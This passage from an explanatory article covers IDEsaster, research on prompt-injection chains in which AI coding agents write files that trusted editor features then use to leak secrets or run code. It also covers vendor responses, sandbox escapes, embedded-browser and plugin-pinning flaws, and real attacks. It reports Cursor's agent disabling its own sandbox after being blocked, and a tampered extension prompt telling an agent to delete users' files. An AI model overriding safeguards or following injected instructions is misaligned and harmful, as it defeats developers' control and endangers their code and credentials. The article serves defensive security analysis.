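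Marzouk also reported that 100% of the tools he tested were vulnerable. AI Cyber refers to more than ten products and names ten, but does not give the exact number or explain how he chose them. The case studies cover seven of the ten, omitting Windsurf, Cline and Gemini CLI. Marzouk may have withheld details because some vendors had not yet fixed their products.

The 100% result is also less surprising because six of the ten named products run in VS Code or are built on it, so testing them was closer to repeating one test than to running six independent ones. This overlap supports Marzouk's point about shared editors, but it makes the percentage a poor guide to tools with a different design.

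### "Secure for AI" and what Marzouk recommends

Marzouk believes that vendors of AI coding tools "effectively ignore the base software" when they consider how someone might attack their products. In his view, vendors assume that the editor's features are safe because they have been there for years. He proposes a principle called "Secure for AI", under which the developers of any application should consider that someone may later add an AI agent to it.

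His example is the schema lookup. VS Code's developers turned it on by default because they assumed that if a user can edit a file, a web request triggered by the edit is acceptable. That default should be reconsidered once an agent can edit the file too. The principle is hard to follow for people who wrote a feature years before coding agents existed. It is more practical for whoever adds the agent, who can review the existing features and change the defaults, as Cursor did with schema lookups.

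He advises companies that build coding tools to:

- limit each tool to what it needs, for instance by letting the agent write only to the source code folder
- ask the user before sensitive actions
- strengthen the standing instructions given to the model, and stop offering older models that are easier to trick
- test for flaws such as command injection and access to files outside the project
- assume that an attacker controls the agent, and give it nothing they would not give an attacker.

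Developers who use the tools should turn off editor features they don't need, work only on projects they trust, and check web pages for hidden instructions before giving the pages to the agent. They should also keep monitoring the MCP servers they connect to, because a trustworthy server can be hacked or pass on text from strangers.

Restricting the agent to the source code folder would keep it away from the editor's settings, but the schema leak would still work because JSON files are normal in source code. Turning off schema lookups stops that leak but doesn't prevent attacks that use the editor's settings.

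According to Resilient Cyber, Marzouk considers isolation the most important control. This means running the coding tool in a container or virtual machine, separate from the rest of the computer. Many tools can isolate only the commands that the agent runs, but in IDEsaster attacks the editor runs the program or sends the request, so the editor has to be isolated as well. Even then, an attacker could steal any code and passwords the developer had put in the container, unless the container also restricted network access.

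## How was IDEsaster received, and have later findings supported it?

Vendors had already fixed many of the flaws in Marzouk's case studies when he announced IDEsaster in December 2025. Anthropic relied on a warning for Claude Code, which leaves open how much a vendor owes developers who have chosen to trust a project. Press reports often used the name for everything Marzouk had found, not just the new attack chain. The strongest support for the chain came in July 2026, when another team found that several coding agents could escape their sandboxes by writing files that trusted programs later ran.

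### Fixes, warnings and missed deadlines

The makers of Cursor and Roo Code fixed flaws from all three case studies, and each flaw has a CVE. Microsoft fixed two such flaws in Copilot, and JetBrains and Zed fixed one each. The Hacker News lists the schema leak in Copilot and Kiro without a CVE and doesn't say whether Microsoft and Amazon fixed it. Anthropic responded to the schema leak and the settings attack in Claude Code with a security warning.

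AI Cyber reported that several vendors acknowledged the flaws but did not fix them within the usual 90 days, so Marzouk withheld the exact prompts. Withholding them probably gave users only limited protection, because The Hacker News had described the editor features involved, and Resilient Cyber notes that fairly simple prompts are enough for the schema leak. Marzouk blamed the delays on the rush to add AI to products, and suspected that some vendors "potentially don't even understand" how serious the flaws were.

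Some coverage counted an AWS advisory among the responses to IDEsaster. This was probably bulletin AWS-2025-019, AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), which came out on 7 October, two months before Marzouk's announcement. AWS wrote it in response to Rehberger's Month of AI Bugs, and it doesn't mention IDEsaster. It covers three updates:

- On 17 July, Amazon Q Developer began asking for approval before running certain commands that search files or print text.
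- On 29 July, it began asking before running network commands that could leak data through domain lookups.
- On 1 August, Kiro began asking before the agent could run code by way of the editor's settings or the MCP settings.

The Kiro update overlaps with IDEsaster because it covers the settings of the base IDE. The update was incomplete because it added an approval request only to Supervised mode. Kiro's other mode, Autopilot, still didn't ask for approval. AWS thanks MaccariTA, Embrace The Red and the firm HiddenLayer in the bulletin, but doesn't specify who found what.

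The bulletin lists no CVEs, and Embrace The Red had already criticised Amazon for fixing a serious flaw without assigning it a CVE. In 2026 AWS assigned CVEs to comparable flaws. One of these flaws, described in AWS's *Arbitrary code execution via crafted project files in Kiro IDE* (2026), let an attacker's code run when a developer opened a malicious project folder.

### Is a warning enough?

The argument for a warning is that the developer has already decided to trust the project. VS Code's Workspace Trust feature asks developers whether they trust a new project folder. Building and testing software means running it, so anyone who trusts a project has accepted that its code will run. A malicious project could then do harm without any agent, and further prompts would mostly interrupt people whose projects are safe.

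Anthropic and Microsoft both cited Workspace Trust in 2026 when they declined reports from Forever Security about browsers built into their coding tools. *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (Zorz, 2026) quotes Forever's Gal Weizman, who replied that AI tools are unusable in a project the developer doesn't trust, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'". Anthropic's position may be less firm than it looks, since it declined the report Forever filed on 23 July but accepted one Noma Security filed the next day.

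Trusting a project also doesn't mean trusting everything the agent reads while working on it. A developer may reasonably trust a colleague's code and later ask the agent to consult a web page that contains hidden instructions. The developer answered the trust prompt before the page was involved, so that decision didn't cover the page.

Marzouk would instead make the default safe and, according to Resilient Cyber, hard for users to override. His case is strongest for the schema lookup. Few people who trust a project would expect a proposed edit to send out one of their passwords, and most would lose little if the editor stopped fetching schemas automatically. Safe defaults are harder to choose for editor settings, because many projects need settings that tell the editor which programs to run. A vendor could still require approval when the agent changes such a setting and let developers change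 it by hand.

Amazon moved in this direction when it fixed a flaw in Amazon Q Developer. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), commands in a malicious project's configuration files could run automatically. AWS treated this as a vulnerability even though it required the user to have trusted the workspace. The Next Web's *A single config file in a cloned repository could steal your AWS* reported that Amazon now requires explicit approval before any MCP server starts and limits which of the user's environment variables a server can read. The second measure is more valuable because it helps protect the access keys developers often keep in those variables, even when they approve a server without looking closely.

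### Press coverage and expert comment

An early report in The Hacker News was slightly inconsistent about what the name IDEsaster covered. It first applied the name to all of the 30 or more vulnerabilities, but further down it separated the new chain from the older ones. Readers who stopped after two paragraphs would have missed that distinction.

Later coverage varied in accuracy. BeyondMachines' *Researchers report a vulnerability class in AI-Powered development tools dubbed IDEsaster* correctly used the name for a class of vulnerabilities and gave the total number of flaws as the result of the whole investigation. But it extended the class to "virtually all" AI-powered IDEs, when Marzouk had tested only a sample. It also advised readers to make their tools always ask for approval, which would stop the settings attacks but not a schema leak that happens during the preview. Tom's Hardware's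 *Critical flaws found in AI development tools are dubbed an 'IDEsaster'* put the total next to "a universal attack chain", so readers could easily conclude that all of the flaws used that chain, which Marzouk has not claimed.

The newsletter Vibe Code Directory did not make the distinction at all. It led with the 100% figure and described IDEsaster as exposing more than 30 flaws. Its heading was "The Security Disaster Nobody Saw Coming", although Rehberger had published similar attacks on many of the same products throughout August.

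In January 2026, the academic researchers Maloyan and Namiot also got the numbers wrong, crediting the project with "30+ CVEs" when the correct number was 24. The mistake is small, but it implies that every finding has a public record that others can check.

Independent assessment of IDEsaster is harder to find. The Hacker News report and the two interviews contain no comment on it from Willison, Rehberger or any other outside expert. The Hacker News quoted Rein Daelman of the security company Aikido, but about PromptPwnd, a separate class of attack on agents connected to GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs for code repositories. Marzouk welcomed that work as "another example" of why developers need his "Secure for AI" principle. He told Resilient Cyber that the same gap probably exists in cloud services and collaboration tools, which also predate AI agents.

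The interviews are useful mainly for his views on defence. He wants tools to ask for approval before sensitive actions, but he also thinks that frequent requests wear developers down. A tool can meet both concerns by asking only rarely, but then something else has to make the actions it doesn't ask about safe, which helps explain why he puts isolation first. He also expects companies to keep choosing usefulness over security unless someone imposes strong limits.

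### Sandbox escapes through trusted programs

In July 2026, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel of Pillar Security, which had also disclosed the Rules File Backdoor, reported ways around the sandboxes and other boundaries in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity (*The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, 2026). A sandbox restricts which parts of a machine a program can reach. In almost every case the agent got around it indirectly, by writing something inside the permitted area that a trusted program outside later ran, loaded or treated as safe.

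When that trusted program is part of the editor, the attack follows the chain Marzouk described. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* mentions a Python editor extension that looks up which program should run the code, and a Git integration that scans the project. Marzouk's case studies also include an attack through the program an editor runs for Git. Some of the other escapes are probably better described as related attacks, since Gemini CLI runs in a terminal and the program outside its sandbox need not be an editor.

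This is good evidence for his argument because it came from a different team more than seven months later and covers two products, Codex and Antigravity, that were not among the ten AI Cyber named. It also shows a limit of patching individual settings files. By then, Cursor had fixed flaws from all three of Marzouk's case studies but was still vulnerable to this general kind of attack.

The results also support his advice to isolate the whole coding tool, including the editor. The Next Web reported that vendors patched most of the flaws but that Google downgraded the two affecting its products.

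### Embedded browsers and swapped plugins

Two other disclosures in 2026 covered several coding tools at once, and they support Marzouk less directly. On 29 October, Forever Security published flaws in the browsers built into Cursor, Copilot, Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop. Because any page may be hostile, a normal browser prevents pages from running commands on the computer and local files from reading other files. Vendors had loosened such rules so that the AI could preview a project or read an open page. In Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, a developer who clicked a link to a malicious file in a project could expose the rest of the disk. Zorz reported that Codex and VS Code still had no fix.

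In these flaws, as in IDEsaster, a tool trusts a component that an attacker can reach, but the cause is different. The editor features Marzouk studied were old and unchanged, and adding an agent made them dangerous. Here, the vendors weakened a browser to suit the agent. The file-reading attacks also differ in that the harm starts when a person clicks a link.

The attack on Cursor's browser is closer to Marzouk's concerns. A web page hid a command behind a harmless-looking button. The agent asked to run the command, and the developer could approve it with one keypress. Cursor's sandbox blocked the first attempt, so the agent turned off the sandbox and tried again, which the page had not told it to do. Cursor has since fixed this. The attack shows why Marzouk wants protections that are hard to override, and the agent should not be able to override them either.

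Plugin4Shell, which the security company AIR disclosed on 17 September, belongs to another class. It affected Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Gemini CLI, all of which can install plugins from online marketplaces. A marketplace may review a plugin and then "pin" it by recording the exact version it approved. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* explains that the agents requested the pinned version but never checked that they had received it. An attacker who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore supply different code, and the installation would still appear to match the pinned version.

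The attack needs neither a prompt injection nor a feature of the base IDE, so it provides little evidence about Marzouk's chain. It more closely resembles MCPoison, where Cursor also approved one thing and ran another. AIR calls it the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem, which is doubtful, since Pillar had described a way to spread poisoned rule files between projects in March 2025. AIR also sells a plugin marketplace. The flaw was real, however. According to *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI released fixes, Microsoft had not fixed Copilot when AIR published, and Google retired Gemini CLI instead of repairing it.

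### Have attackers used the chain?

No attacker is known to have used the full IDEsaster chain against a real victim. *AI coding tools exploded in 2025* (Lazzaro, 2025), a Fortune article of 15 December, surveyed the attacks known at the time and reported exploits and near misses, but no wide-scale attack through a coding tool. It did not mention IDEsaster or Marzouk.

In one case, a hacker altered the official Amazon Q extension for VS Code, adding a prompt that instructed the agent to delete users' files and disrupt their cloud services. The altered version was available for two days. Amazon said no customer resources were affected, and the hacker reportedly wanted to embarrass the company. In another case, a cryptocurrency developer lost money to a malicious extension for Cursor. Both attacks came through extensions that people installed, so the attackers didn't need to trick an agent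 into triggering an editor feature.

Attacks became more serious in 2026, but the ones Trent describes mostly took similar routes. In a campaign called ClawHavoc, attackers uploaded many malicious skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for agents. The instructions led agents to download and run a program that stole passwords. In an intrusion that the security firm Mandiant reported in September, an attacker hijacked a live session with a coding assistant, which then recommended a poisoned software package. The attacker then released a worm, Shai-Hulud, that spread through about 100 of the victim company's internal repositories.

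Malware from the Shai-Hulud family comes closest to IDEsaster. Some versions add tasks to VS Code's configuration so that the malware runs again when a developer opens the folder. Rehberger mentioned this tasks feature in August 2025, and the method works because, as Marzouk explained, the editor trusts the file's contents. But the malware is already running on the machine when it writes the file, whereas in IDEsaster an agent writes the file because it has followed injected instructions, which gives the attacker a first foothold.

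Attackers may have had easier options, such as malicious skills, which can instruct the agent directly. Trent cites a study by the security company Snyk that found at least one critical problem in about 13% of the skills it examined. The lack of known cases is also weaker evidence that attackers haven't used the schema leak than that they haven't used the attacks that run code, because a stolen password would leave in a single web request of a kind the editor routinely makes, where few companies are likely to look for it.
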